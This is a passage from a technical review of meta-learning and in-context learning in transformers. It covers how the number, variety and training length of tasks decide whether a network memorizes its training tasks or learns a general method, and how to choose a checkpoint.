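The 1-shot differences are within the confidence intervals, but the combined method's 5-shot gain is clearer. The accompanying proof that an inverted penalty improves the error bound assumes that the loss is strongly convex and so has a single minimum, which isn't true of neural networks.

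There is also little reason to expect this method to stop memorization, and the experiments used standard benchmarks with shuffled labels. The extra factor $1-\alpha\delta$ is the same for every task, so it carries no information about the support set, and starting weights that store all the answers could be slightly smaller to compensate. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* targets memorization more directly by pruning the weights that hold stored answers before the inner loop begins.

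*Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) adds complexity penalties to four meta-learning algorithms to improve their general performance, and tests them on Omniglot or MiniImagenet. One penalises the spectral norm, the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input, and the other penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Both improved accuracy, and the spectral norm penalty improved it more. These benchmarks normally shuffle their labels, so the gains probably come from reducing learner overfitting. Like weight decay, both penalties limit the size of the weights without adding noise, and the pose experiments give little reason to expect that to stop a network from storing its answers.

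## Choosing how many training tasks to use, and how varied

Altered labels and penalties work with the tasks an engineer already has, but another option is to train on more tasks. Memorizing the answers to fifty thousand tasks takes far more of a network's capacity than memorizing the answers to fifty, while a general method of learning from examples takes the same capacity for either number. Most research on how many tasks a network needs before it learns the general method instead of memorizing uses transformers and artificial problems, where researchers can create as many tasks as they like.

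### How a transformer reads its support set

A transformer is an amortised learner, like the CNP. It takes the labelled examples as a sequence with the query at the end, and its attention layers let the query use each example separately, whereas the CNP averages the support set into one summary.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of 100 images. Each position held an image and the label of the image before it, and the network had to predict the current image's label. Each sequence therefore gave 100 predictions, the first with no support examples and the last with 99.

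This makes the learner easy to test. The first prediction plays the part of MAML's pre-update accuracy, and the network has trained with an empty support set, so the result is meaningful. Comparing the first and last predictions, on training tasks and on new ones, separates three outcomes:

| What the network does | Training tasks, first prediction | Training tasks, last prediction | New tasks, last prediction |
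|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the examples | Good | Good | Poor |
| Uses the examples to identify a stored task | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Learns the task from the examples | Poor | Good | Good |

A network that has memorized its training tasks, and uses the support set to identify which one it has been given, passes every test for whether it ignores task data. Its accuracy rises as it is given more examples, and its answers change when it is given a support set from another training task. It still fails on new tasks because it can only choose among the tasks it has stored.

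### Thousands of tasks from one dataset

Kirsch and colleagues made their tasks from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each task $k$ they drew a random matrix $A_k$ and a random reordering $\rho_k$ of the ten labels, and applied them to every image and label:

$$x'=A_k\,x,\qquad y'=\rho_k(y).$$

Each new pixel is a random weighted sum of all the old ones. A person could not read the result, but similar images stay similar, so a learner can still match a query to the labelled examples.

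Each task keeps its matrix and label order throughout training, whereas meta-augmentation changes the labels in every episode. A network that recognises the scrambling from a single image can therefore identify the task and predict the label from memory. Memorization is difficult only because there are so many tasks.

Kirsch and colleagues trained ordinary networks on one image at a time as a query-only baseline. The number of tasks these networks could fit grew in proportion to their size. This was also true of transformers up to a point, but large transformers trained on many tasks could fit a seemingly unlimited number, and they also worked on new scramblings.

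The three outcomes appeared in order as the number of tasks grew. With few tasks, the transformer's accuracy was the same at the start and end of a sequence. With more tasks, accuracy improved within the sequence, but only on training tasks. General learning needed at least $2^{13}=8{,}192$ tasks. It then extended to Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, where a transformer trained only on digits reached 62.2% accuracy after 99 examples. MAML reached 48.4%, and an ordinary network updated on the same examples reached 50.8%. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the transformer reached only 19.4%, compared with 10% for guessing.

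#### Runs near the transition

Kirsch and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer on several different numbers of tasks, using 32 random seeds for each. Almost every run either memorized or learned to identify the tasks, or learned the general method. Some runs began to learn the general method at about 6,000 tasks, and with more tasks, all of them did. Near this transition, an engineer could get either result from the same data depending on the random seed, and adding tasks removes that dependence.

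The runs that generalized had lower training loss than the runs that memorized, whereas in the pose task they had higher loss. A small network can't store thousands of tasks accurately, so the loss of the memorizing runs rose as tasks were added. The pose task had only fifty objects, which the network could store accurately. Low training loss is therefore a good sign only when the network is too small to memorize its tasks.

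#### Memory and batch size

General learning also depends on a network's working memory, which is how much information it can hold while processing the support set. Kirsch and colleagues compared transformers with several recurrent networks and found that the size of this memory predicted performance much better than the number of weights did. Transformers have a large working memory because their attention layers store a record of every example, while recurrent networks store all the examples in a state of fixed size. On new digit tasks, the transformer reached 73.7% and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, reached 25.4%. A CNP's working memory is its summary, so a CNP with a short summary may not learn a general method however many tasks it trains on, although this study did not include any CNPs.

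Some runs neither memorized nor generalized within the limit of 50,000 updates. Their loss plateaued, barely falling. In one run with 65,536 tasks, the plateau lasted about 35,000 updates before the loss dropped sharply. Training on more tasks lengthened the plateau. Larger batches shortened it in updates, but the network processed more tasks in total before leaving it. An engineer who adds tasks without enlarging the batch may therefore stop a run too early and conclude that it has failed.

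Reducing $\epsilon$ in the Adam optimiser also helped, more than halving the length of the plateau. Adam adds this small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but the gradients on the plateau were so small that the constant held back the updates.

#### Keeping some labels fixed

Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau entirely with another remedy, which used one fixed label order for part of each batch and random orders for the rest. The network first memorized the fixed order and then learned the general method, even when most of the batch used the fixed order. Their main test of generalization used about 34 million tasks, 90% of them with the same order.

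This complicates the advice to shuffle the labels in every task. If 90% of tasks used the same label order and the rest used random ones, a learner that recognised the digit could label it correctly 91% of the time without any examples from the task. Its uncertainty about the label would be only 0.72 bits, compared with 3.32 bits if every task were shuffled.

But in these experiments every task scrambled its images differently, so the network could not easily recognise the digit and had to use the examples even when the label order did not force it to. Ordinary photographs aren't scrambled this way, so the result doesn't show that shuffling the labels in a tenth of the tasks would be enough on MiniImagenet. It does suggest trying partial shuffling when a fully shuffled run is stuck on a plateau, then testing the network on new tasks with fully shuffled labels.

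Kirsch and colleagues don't know how the network gets from the fixed order to the general method. In a parallel result from Singh and colleagues, a layer that had partly learned to store answers helped a new network learn from context.

### The best predictors for linear regression

Accuracy alone rarely shows which method a network has learned. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a problem where they could calculate the best prediction for each method and compare the network's predictions with both.

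Each task is a hidden list of weights $w$, and each label is $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The support set is a sequence of pairs $(x,y)$. The training pool contains $M$ lists of weights, $w_1,\dots,w_M$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each new task has fresh weights from the same distribution.

A learner that knows the pool and cares only about training tasks should take a weighted average of the stored tasks:

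$$\hat w_{\text{pool}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\,(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

A stored task gets a large share $p_i$ if it fits the support examples well. For the full distribution, the best method is ridge regression, which fits a line by least squares with a slight pull towards zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

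The rows of $X$ are the support inputs and $y$ lists their labels. No stored task appears in this formula.

Suppose each task has a single weight, the slope of a line, and the pool contains only the slopes 1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.25.

| True slope | Support examples $(x,y)$ | Slope from stored tasks | Slope from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stored) | (1, 1) | 0.999 | 0.80 |
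| 2 (new) | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 2 (new) | Ten copies of each of these | 1.00 | 1.99 |

On the stored task, one example is enough for the weighted average to give almost the exact slope, while ridge regression's estimate is still 20% too low. On the new task, the weighted average gives the nearest stored slope, and more examples can't change that. At $x=3$ it predicts 3, but the right answer is 6. A learner like this uses its support set very well by every measure except performance on new tasks.

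### A threshold in the number of tasks

In the main experiments of Raventós and colleagues, each task had eight weights, each sequence had up to 16 examples, and the transformer had eight layers. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the weighted average, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it gradually became more like ridge regression.

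A sharper boundary appeared when they kept the tasks the same and trained on more sequences from each. The extra training made the network memorize more when there were up to $2^{14}=16{,}384$ tasks, but brought it closer to ridge regression when there were $2^{15}=32{,}768$ or more, even though the weighted average would have given a lower training loss.

They also tested tasks midway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the network did as badly on these as the weighted average, but with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

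The network probably did not get this result by storing its tasks and blurring them together. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the stored tasks in the weighted average by whatever amount gave the best results on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. Too little capacity is also an unlikely explanation. A network of this size has about 1.6 million weights in its layers, which at 3.6 bits each could hold 32,768 lists of eight numbers with more than 20 bits for every number.

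The threshold depends on the network and the problem. For a network with four layers, each half as wide as those of the main network, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, so a larger model may need more tasks to get the same behaviour. Widening the main network had no further effect. With 8, 16 and 32 weights per task, the threshold was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks, a modest increase given how quickly the range of possible tasks grows. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

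A much simpler model may need far fewer tasks. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that a single layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer, needs only a small number of independent training tasks to perform nearly as well as optimally tuned ridge regression. Such a model has little ability to store separate tasks.

### Why more tasks favour adaptation

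Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat a transformer's prediction as a mixture of two predictors, one that averages the stored tasks and one that works for the full distribution. The odds in favour of the memorizing predictor after $t$ training steps on $M$ tasks are

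$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{general})}=\gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\Delta C(M).$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's training loss is, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex that predictor is. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly the network learns from data. If the two terms are equal, the mixture gives each predictor half the weight.

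Adding tasks changes both terms in favour of the general predictor. The memorizing predictor must store more, so $\Delta C$ grows. The stored tasks also cover more of the possible range, so averaging them gives nearly the same predictions as the general method, and $\Delta L$ shrinks. Longer training favours the memorizing predictor, because the first term grows with $t$.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants for each configuration, using 11 training runs, and tested the formula on linear regression, classification and drawing coloured balls from urns. In linear regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. The fitted penalty for complexity fell as the networks got wider, which is consistent with larger models having higher thresholds.

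The formula's weak point is its measure of complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the computer code and stored data for each predictor, which may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a transformer. In three classification settings, the formula gave wrong results until they multiplied the size of the general predictor's code by five. The directions of these effects are therefore more reliable than any threshold the formula gives for a new problem.

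They also dispute that a network above the threshold will only get closer to the general method. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorizing one. This doesn't contradict the earlier measurements, which tracked only the distance to ridge regression. But passing the threshold may delay memorization without preventing it.

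#### The circuits behind each method

In the Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, a network that uses the general method forms an *induction head*. The first attention layer attaches a copy of the previous state to each state. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them. If A led to B three times and to C once, the network predicts B with a probability of about three quarters, whether or not the chain appeared in training.

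The network recalls a stored chain by forming what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes into a summary, and decodes the summary together with the current state. A conditional neural process (CNP) follows the same steps. When they replaced one sequence's summary with the summary of a sequence from another chain, the network's predictions followed the second chain.

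The threshold of about 94 chains, which depends on how fast each circuit forms, is the lower of two. Between it and the upper threshold, an estimated 7,000 chains, the network learns the general method first but can still memorize the chains with enough further training. Above the upper threshold, it apparently never memorizes them. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from shorter runs, and a second estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorized, gave about 5,000.

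The upper threshold seems to depend mainly on the decoder. In a simplified version of the task recognition head, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold about tenfold, while adding one to the encoder hardly changed it. The network could tell thousands of chains apart more easily than it could retrieve the right probabilities for each. This suggests that a CNP with a larger decoder can store more tasks, and so needs more training tasks to prevent memorization.

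An encode-average-decode design can also learn the general method. The simplified network did so when it trained on enough chains and its summary could hold about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition between ten states. When it trained on few chains, it memorized them even if the summary was large enough.

#### Data per task

More tasks also raise the amount of data a learner needs before memorizing pays off. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive this for documents drawn from a fixed set of topics, where each topic has its own word frequencies. With $D$ topics, $K$ words in the vocabulary and $n$ words of training text, the best possible learner falls short of perfect knowledge of the topics by a loss of about

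$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2n}.$$

The numerator is the total number of free parameters in all the topics. For 512 topics and 32 words, getting within 0.01 nats takes about 800,000 words of text, and doubling the number of topics doubles this. The general method is to count the words in the current document, and the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics. Transformers trained on this problem followed the predicted curve closely.

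The formula doesn't predict when a network will memorize on other problems. Raventós and colleagues trained their regression transformers on about two billion examples in their standard runs. With 32,768 tasks of eight weights each, that is about 7,800 examples per weight, easily enough for an ideal learner to learn every task, but the networks stayed close to ridge regression.

### Variety as well as number

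Training on many similar tasks may teach a network only about that kind of task. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied the variety of training tasks separately from their number, using linear regression with ten weights. They treated each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and drew the training tasks from within a set angle of one fixed direction. A small angle gives similar tasks, and 180 degrees includes all possible tasks.

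Even when every sequence used a new task, networks trained on tasks from a region of less than about 120 degrees did well only on new tasks from that region. Networks trained on wider regions did about equally well on all tasks, including those that pointed the opposite way. With noisy labels, the change came at about 135 degrees.

These angles are less encouraging than they seem, because in ten dimensions most directions lie nearly at right angles to any given one. The region within 120 degrees of a central direction therefore covers about 94% of all possible tasks, and the region within 135 degrees covers more than 99%. The networks did extrapolate to some test tasks 60 degrees from the nearest training task, but only after training on nearly the whole range. Training on half the range, within 90 degrees, was not enough for full generalization.

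Goddard and colleagues then limited the number of tasks as well, training 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from regions of different sizes. Some networks fitted only their training tasks, some also handled new tasks from the same region, and some handled tasks from anywhere. The number of tasks a network needed depended on how varied they were.

Variety can also make training faster. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a two-stage process in which the network first learns what the tasks have in common, then learns their differences much more quickly. Kirsch and colleagues found that more tasks lengthened the plateau, but their tasks were scrambled in unrelated ways, so they had less in common for the network to learn first.

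*Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) bounds the error on new tasks, and this bound also depends on shared structure. In the bound, the benefit of extra training tasks follows a power law whose exponent depends on the intrinsic dimensions of the tasks and inputs, or the number of independent ways each can vary. If the poses of different objects differ only in where zero is set, one number describes each task and a modest collection of tasks may cover the range, but tasks that differ in dozens of independent ways need many more.

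### Choosing a number for a real system

The published thresholds range from about 94 to about 66,000 tasks, so none of them can serve as a target for another system. An engineer can measure the effect of task count by training on a quarter, half and all of the available tasks, with the same number of updates and several seeds for each. If accuracy on held-out tasks is higher with the full set than with half of it, more tasks would probably help.

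Another test uses Raventós and colleagues' procedure of keeping the tasks the same and adding more examples of each. If performance improves on the training tasks but drops on new ones, there are too few tasks, and more data from the same tasks will make the problem worse.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) proposes tracking the gap between new-task error and training error, divided by the training error. A training error of 0.1 and a new-task error of 0.7 give a ratio of 6. In that paper's model, a ratio of about 5 roughly separated memorization from generalization. The cut-off may differ in other settings, and the ratio can't distinguish memorization from learner overfitting, but it should fall as tasks are added.

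The engineer also has to decide what counts as a task. For a real system, the useful count is the number of separate things a memorizing network would have to store, such as objects, patients or users. Full shuffling turns MiniImagenet into a vast number of tasks, but a memorizing network still has only 64 classes to store. In the regression experiments, every new task added something to store.

When the labelling budget is fixed, this evidence favours more tasks with fewer examples each. With 10,000 images to label, 500 objects with 20 views each are probably better than 100 objects with 100 views each, as long as 20 views are enough for both a support set and some queries. The new objects should differ from the old ones in the ways that future objects will. The engineer can check this by holding out a whole kind of task, such as all the sofas, instead of a random selection.

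The thresholds found with artificial tasks are hard to transfer to real ones. The artificial training tasks are drawn independently from a known distribution, and the new tasks come from the same distribution. Real tasks come in families, so a thousand of them may contain little variety. Four in five of the drug assays, for example, concerned kinases. Raventós and colleagues point out that for language models, it isn't clear how to divide the training text into tasks.

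Remembering the training tasks is sometimes useful. For example, a factory with forty machines may need a model that can tell from a few readings which machine produced them. Identifying a stored task is then the best solution, because it needs the fewest examples. Goddard and colleagues found the same advantage in regression, where networks trained on a narrow range of tasks beat ordinary least squares on new tasks from that range when the support set was small.

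## Deciding how long to train

Even with enough tasks, a transformer that has learned to answer from its support set can switch to answers stored in its weights if training continues. The training loss keeps falling throughout, so the engineer can't see the switch in an ordinary training log and has to choose when to stop as carefully as the number of tasks.

### Sequences with two routes to the answer

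*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the experiment that most later work builds on. Each sequence contains eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a query image to label. The characters come from Omniglot's set of 1,623, and each keeps the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight images show the query's character and three show one other character, so picking the most common label doesn't help. The network can label the query in these sequences by either in-context or in-weights learning.

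Two kinds of test sequence tell these apart:

- **In-context test.** The sequence has four images of each of two characters that were absent from training, labelled 0 and 1 at random. Stored labels are useless here, and guessing between 0 and 1 scores 50%.
- **In-weights test.** The characters have their usual labels, but none of the eight images shows the query's character. Only a stored label can help, and guessing scores about 1 in 1,600.

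A larger share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning, as did raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. In some runs with fewer bursty sequences, the network first learned in context and then moved towards using stored labels, but training stopped at 500,000 steps.

### When in-context learning rises and fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. They used only bursty sequences, so the network could always answer from the examples in the sequence. At 500,000 steps, 1% of the way through, in-context accuracy had not yet peaked. It later peaked and then slowly declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly rose. The network already classified every training query correctly, but its loss could still fall because the loss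 also depends on how much probability the network assigns to the right label.

In 2025, Singh and colleagues timed the switch in their two-layer transformer by swapping the two labels in the context, as with the numbers for dogs and cats. The network had both abilities from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, or roughly 94,000 to 625,000 updates. It mostly gave the swapped label early in this period and the original label by the end.

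The 2023 experiments also varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak in-context accuracy | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More images per character | Higher, up to a point | Faster |
| Wider network | Higher | Slower |
| Deeper network | No clear trend | About the same |
| Moderately uneven character frequencies | Reached much later | Slow |
| Moderate penalty on squared weights | Not a consistent effect | None seen in the time tested |

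With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 images each. This supports the earlier advice to spend a labelling budget on more tasks instead of more examples per task.

The weight penalty was the most reliable remedy, but with it the network learned little or nothing in its weights. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never developed. Each setting was run with only two seeds.

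The number of stored tasks also affects whether a good stopping point exists. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to classify points in three dimensions, using a fixed set of labeling rules. With two rules, it memorized them at once. With 4, 8 or 16 rules, it first learned in context and then lost that ability. With 512 or more, the ability lasted much better. In the 16-rule run, accuracy on new rules fell while accuracy on the training rules was still rising.

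*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* has a similar result for regression tasks with ten weights. With 100 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell steadily. With ten tasks, training only increased this error, so no stopping point would have helped.

### A gate between two predictors

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the switch with a model that has two predictors and a gate:

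$$f=\alpha\,g+(1-\alpha)\,h.$$

The in-weights predictor $g$ takes only the query as input. The in-context predictor $h$ takes a vote among the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. The gate $\alpha$ can vary by input, so the model can use stored labels for common characters and the context for rare ones.

The best gate picks whichever predictor has the lower expected error on new data. Training can find it without a separate test set, because each fresh training example acts as a small test when it first arrives. The in-weights predictor improves with every sighting of an input. After $n$ sightings, with $C$ possible labels, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

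$$\frac{C-1}{2}\,\frac{\ln n}{n}.$$

Training can't remove all of the in-context predictor's loss, because a soft vote always gives some weight to the wrong examples. Suppose three of eight examples match the query, and the vote can give a match at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of a non-match. If the other five examples have wrong labels, the right label gets at most $3/(3+5/7.4)\approx0.82$ of the vote, so the loss is at least 0.20. If there are ten possible labels and a given input always has the same one, the in-weights loss falls below 0.20 after the input has been seen about 100 times. From then on, the gate should choose the stored answer.

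Bryan Chan and colleagues tested the idea on Omniglot with 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones. The transformer never learned the common characters in context. It learned the rare ones in context at first but later lost the ability. A rare character appeared about 200 times in 100,000 updates, while a common one appeared about 200 times in the first 200 updates, which may have been too few for in-context learning to develop.

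They also found that on synthetic data with ten classes, doubling the input noise kept in-context learning from fading, even with a million training examples. The noise makes it hard to recognise a query and recall its label, as the gate model predicts. But each context in this experiment held a single example, which came from the query's class 90% of the time, so a network could be right that often by copying that example's label without comparing any inputs. The result is therefore weak evidence that noise would preserve a more useful kind of in-context learning.

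One Omniglot result contradicts the model. With very noisy images, a network trained only to use stored labels never did better than one trained only to use the context. Under the model, the gate should therefore have kept selecting the context, but the ordinary transformer lost its in-context learning as the amount of training data grew.

### Competition and cooperation inside the network

The gate model treats the two predictors as separate, but in a real transformer they share parts. In experiments from 2025, Singh and colleagues found that a partly formed store of answers can help in-context learning develop, and they also located the switch between the two predictors.

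In their two-layer network, the first layer initially adds information about each image to the label that follows it. The second layer can then find the image that matches the query and copy its label. Later, the first layer stops attending to the preceding image. The second layer still copies a label from the context, but now selects the one that the weights associate with the query.

Two substitutions support this account. When the researchers put the finished second layer into versions of the network from after the first phase of training, behaviour hardly changed. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, behaviour stayed as it was at that point. The switch must therefore happen almost entirely in the first layer, where the two methods require the same attention heads to do different things.

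Singh and colleagues suspected that stored answers win, even when both methods can solve the task, because matching two different drawings of a character is harder than matching a drawing to a fixed label. They tested this by putting the query image among the labelled examples, so that the match was exact. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one, although larger networks lose it so slowly that this run is less conclusive. The results support the idea that in-context learning fades when it is slightly less accurate than stored answers. Engineers can rarely use this as a remedy, because a support set that contains the query gives away the answer.

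### Generalisation as an early stage of memorization

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, obtained the same rise and fall with kernel regression, a much simpler learner. It predicts from how similar a new input is to the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity, and has no layers or attention heads that could compete. They applied it to linear regression tasks like those of Raventós and colleagues, where the memorizing method averages the stored tasks and the general method is ridge regression.

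They found that kernel regression learns the memorizing solution piece by piece, starting with simple polynomials. It first predicts from the average training task. Next it learns a term that multiplies each support label by its input and then by the query,

$$\Big(\sum_i y_i\,x_i\Big)\cdot x^*,$$

which approximates ridge regression when the support set is large. The more complicated terms come last, and they pull each prediction towards a stored task. Error on new tasks is lowest just before these last terms appear.

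The earlier example with stored slopes of 1 and −1 shows why stopping partway helps. If $s=\sum_i x_iy_i$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the memorizing estimate of the slope is

$$\hat w=\tanh\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1. Suppose the support inputs are always 1 and 2. Without noise, $s$ is 5 on one training task and −5 on the other, and the straight line $\hat w=s/5$ gives the right slope for both. A new task with slope 2 has $s=10$. The line gives the right answer, 2, while the curve gives 1. A learner that has fitted only the line does well on new tasks because it has not yet learned where the curve flattens.

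For short support sets, the early stage only roughly approximates ridge regression. In the theory, the simple term captures a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the right answer, where $L$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of weights. With 16 examples and eight weights, that fraction is 64%, though a later term can supply some of the rest.

#### Choosing the tasks instead of adding more

The complicated terms depend on irregularities in the set of training tasks, so removing those irregularities should delay memorization. In three dimensions, Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks with an average of zero and equal spread in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. They trained a network with fixed random features, giving it 96 examples per task. It began to generalise after about a million training sequences and became nearly perfect on new tasks. After a billion sequences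 it still had not memorized the four tasks, although in theory it eventually would.

They then trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks with eight weights each. The sets of tasks all had zero average and equal spread but differed in kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur. The transformer generalized and then memorized when the tasks had the kurtosis that random sampling normally produces. Memorization began later when kurtosis was reduced to 30% of that level, and when it was reduced to zero, the transformer kept generalizing until training ended.

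These results qualify the thresholds for the number of tasks, because 256 tasks led to memorization in one run and lasting generalization in another. They are hard to use in practice because the researchers' tasks were lists of numbers they could adjust freely, and nobody can adjust the fourth-order statistics of a set of patients or photographed objects. The theory also covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

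### Where the explanations disagree

All of these accounts predict that in-context learning can fade while the training loss falls, so other results are more useful for telling the accounts apart.

The kurtosis experiment shows that how often each task appears is not enough to predict when memorization starts. All the transformers trained on 256 tasks, but they started memorizing at different times. The gate model can fit this result only if it also accounts for how hard the stored answers are to learn. Bryan Chan and colleagues conclude that learnability matters more than the data distribution itself, but their formula for the number of sightings does not include learnability.

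The effect of network width is harder to explain with the gate. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, wider networks were better at in-weights learning when the data allowed nothing else, but not consistently better at in-context learning. If only the predictors' relative error mattered, wider networks should have switched to stored answers sooner. Instead they switched more slowly, as we would expect if the two methods compete for space and a wider network has more of it.

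Turnbull and Simon's kernel learner shows that in-context learning can fade without such competition, but the layer substitutions are direct evidence that competition does occur in transformers. The kernel account also applies better to regression than to Omniglot, because a straight line is a simplified version of an S-shaped curve, while copying a label from the context is not obviously a simplified version of remembering 1,600 arbitrary labels.

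More than one of these processes is probably at work. The gate explains why common classes switch first, shared parts explain the effect of width, and the kernel theory explains why a learner trained on a finite set of tasks generalises at all.

The decline may be slow because, as with MAML and the CNP, a solution that works leaves little error to train the other. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) taught new categories to a network that had already learned to learn from examples. When a simple rule defined the categories and the examples came in an order that suited the network, it made almost no errors from the start, and its weights changed little. When the rule was harder to infer, the network made more errors and learned mainly by changing its weights.

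### Grown and looped transformers

The way a network gets its depth can also affect how long in-context learning lasts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary transformers with grown and looped ones. A grown transformer starts shallow and gains depth during training by copying some of its layers, and the copies then train separately. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times in each forward pass.

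On the Omniglot sequences, the grown model went from 4 layers to 8 after 50,000 steps and to 12 after 100,000. The looped model applied four layers three times. Both kept higher in-context accuracy but had lower in-weights accuracy than an ordinary 12-layer transformer. When the labels changed in every sequence, so that memorization was impossible, both also learned in context earlier than the ordinary transformer.

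An ordinary four-layer transformer also learned in context earlier than the 12-layer one, and with fixed labels it scored similarly to the grown model. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having few separate layers early in training, rather than from growing or looping itself. The looped model's weaker in-weights learning also fits this explanation, since it has only a third as many separate layers to store answers in.

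Kapl and colleagues also trained language models with up to three billion parameters. At that size, the grown model's accuracy on school mathematics problems was about seven points higher than the ordinary model's when both received eight worked examples, and training it took an estimated 26% less computation. The looped model's lead nearly disappeared at eight examples. These gains are useful, but the language models' training text doesn't separate in-context learning from recall as cleanly as Omniglot does. Growing a network is worth trying if in-context learning fades too soon, but it's still necessary to watch for the decline.

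### Choosing a checkpoint

As when choosing between runs, the measure that decides when to stop should be accuracy on held-out tasks. A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside two groups of unseen tasks, one for choosing the stopping point and one for the final score.
2. Save a checkpoint whenever the number of steps has grown by about 20%. This takes only about 60 checkpoints between step 1,000 and step 50 million, and it covers early and late changes equally well.
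3. At each checkpoint, measure accuracy on the first group of unseen tasks. Also run an in-weights test on the training tasks, such as queries whose class is missing from the support set.
4. Continue well past the best checkpoint, for example until training has taken twice as many steps.
5. Return to the checkpoint with the best accuracy on unseen tasks, and measure it once on the second group.

The extra steps in the fourth stage reduce the risk of stopping on a chance dip. With 1,000 independent test queries and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point, and it is larger if many queries come from the same few tasks. A one-point drop at a single checkpoint could therefore easily be chance. A steady fall over several checkpoints, together with rising in-weights accuracy, is much better evidence that the network has begun to switch.

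Low accuracy early in training is not a reason to stop either, because the run may be on a plateau like those Kirsch and colleagues saw. Each seed and learning rate needs its own stopping point, because the timing varies between runs.

The next step depends on how accuracy on unseen tasks changes during training. If it never rises while the training tasks go well, there are probably too few tasks, and stopping earlier will not help. If it rises and then falls, the best checkpoint may be good enough. If not, the engineer can add tasks or penalise the weights most likely to store answers. In the 2023 Omniglot experiments, weight decay reduced the fading when it applied to the image encoder or the feedforward layers, but not when it applied only to the attention layers. If accuracy is still rising when the budget runs out, it has not yet peaked. With enough tasks it may never decline, as Gibson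 and colleagues estimate for their Markov chains.

The unseen tasks must also require the ability that the system will need. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested whether language models were copying an answer from the prompt or building a new one out of the prompt's parts, and found that different aspects of in-context learning developed on different schedules. That study used one controlled task, but performance on a copying test could peak at a different time from the ability to combine examples, so the test would be a poor guide for a system that has to combine them.

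#### Why old checkpoints are worth keeping

Repairing a network after it has memorized its tasks is harder than restoring an earlier version. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a small transformer on a limited set of regression tasks until it could no longer handle new ones. They then estimated how strongly the network's output depended on each direction in its weights, and removed the directions that mattered least on average. Memorized tasks should depend on these directions, because each direction is useful for only a few training sequences.

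Applying this repair to one feedforward layer improved performance on new tasks but reduced it on the training tasks. Applying it to the attention layer of the same block only hurt performance. At best, the repair closed about half the gap to the performance early stopping would have given. Restoring a saved checkpoint closes the whole gap and requires only some disk space.

### When losing in-context learning is acceptable

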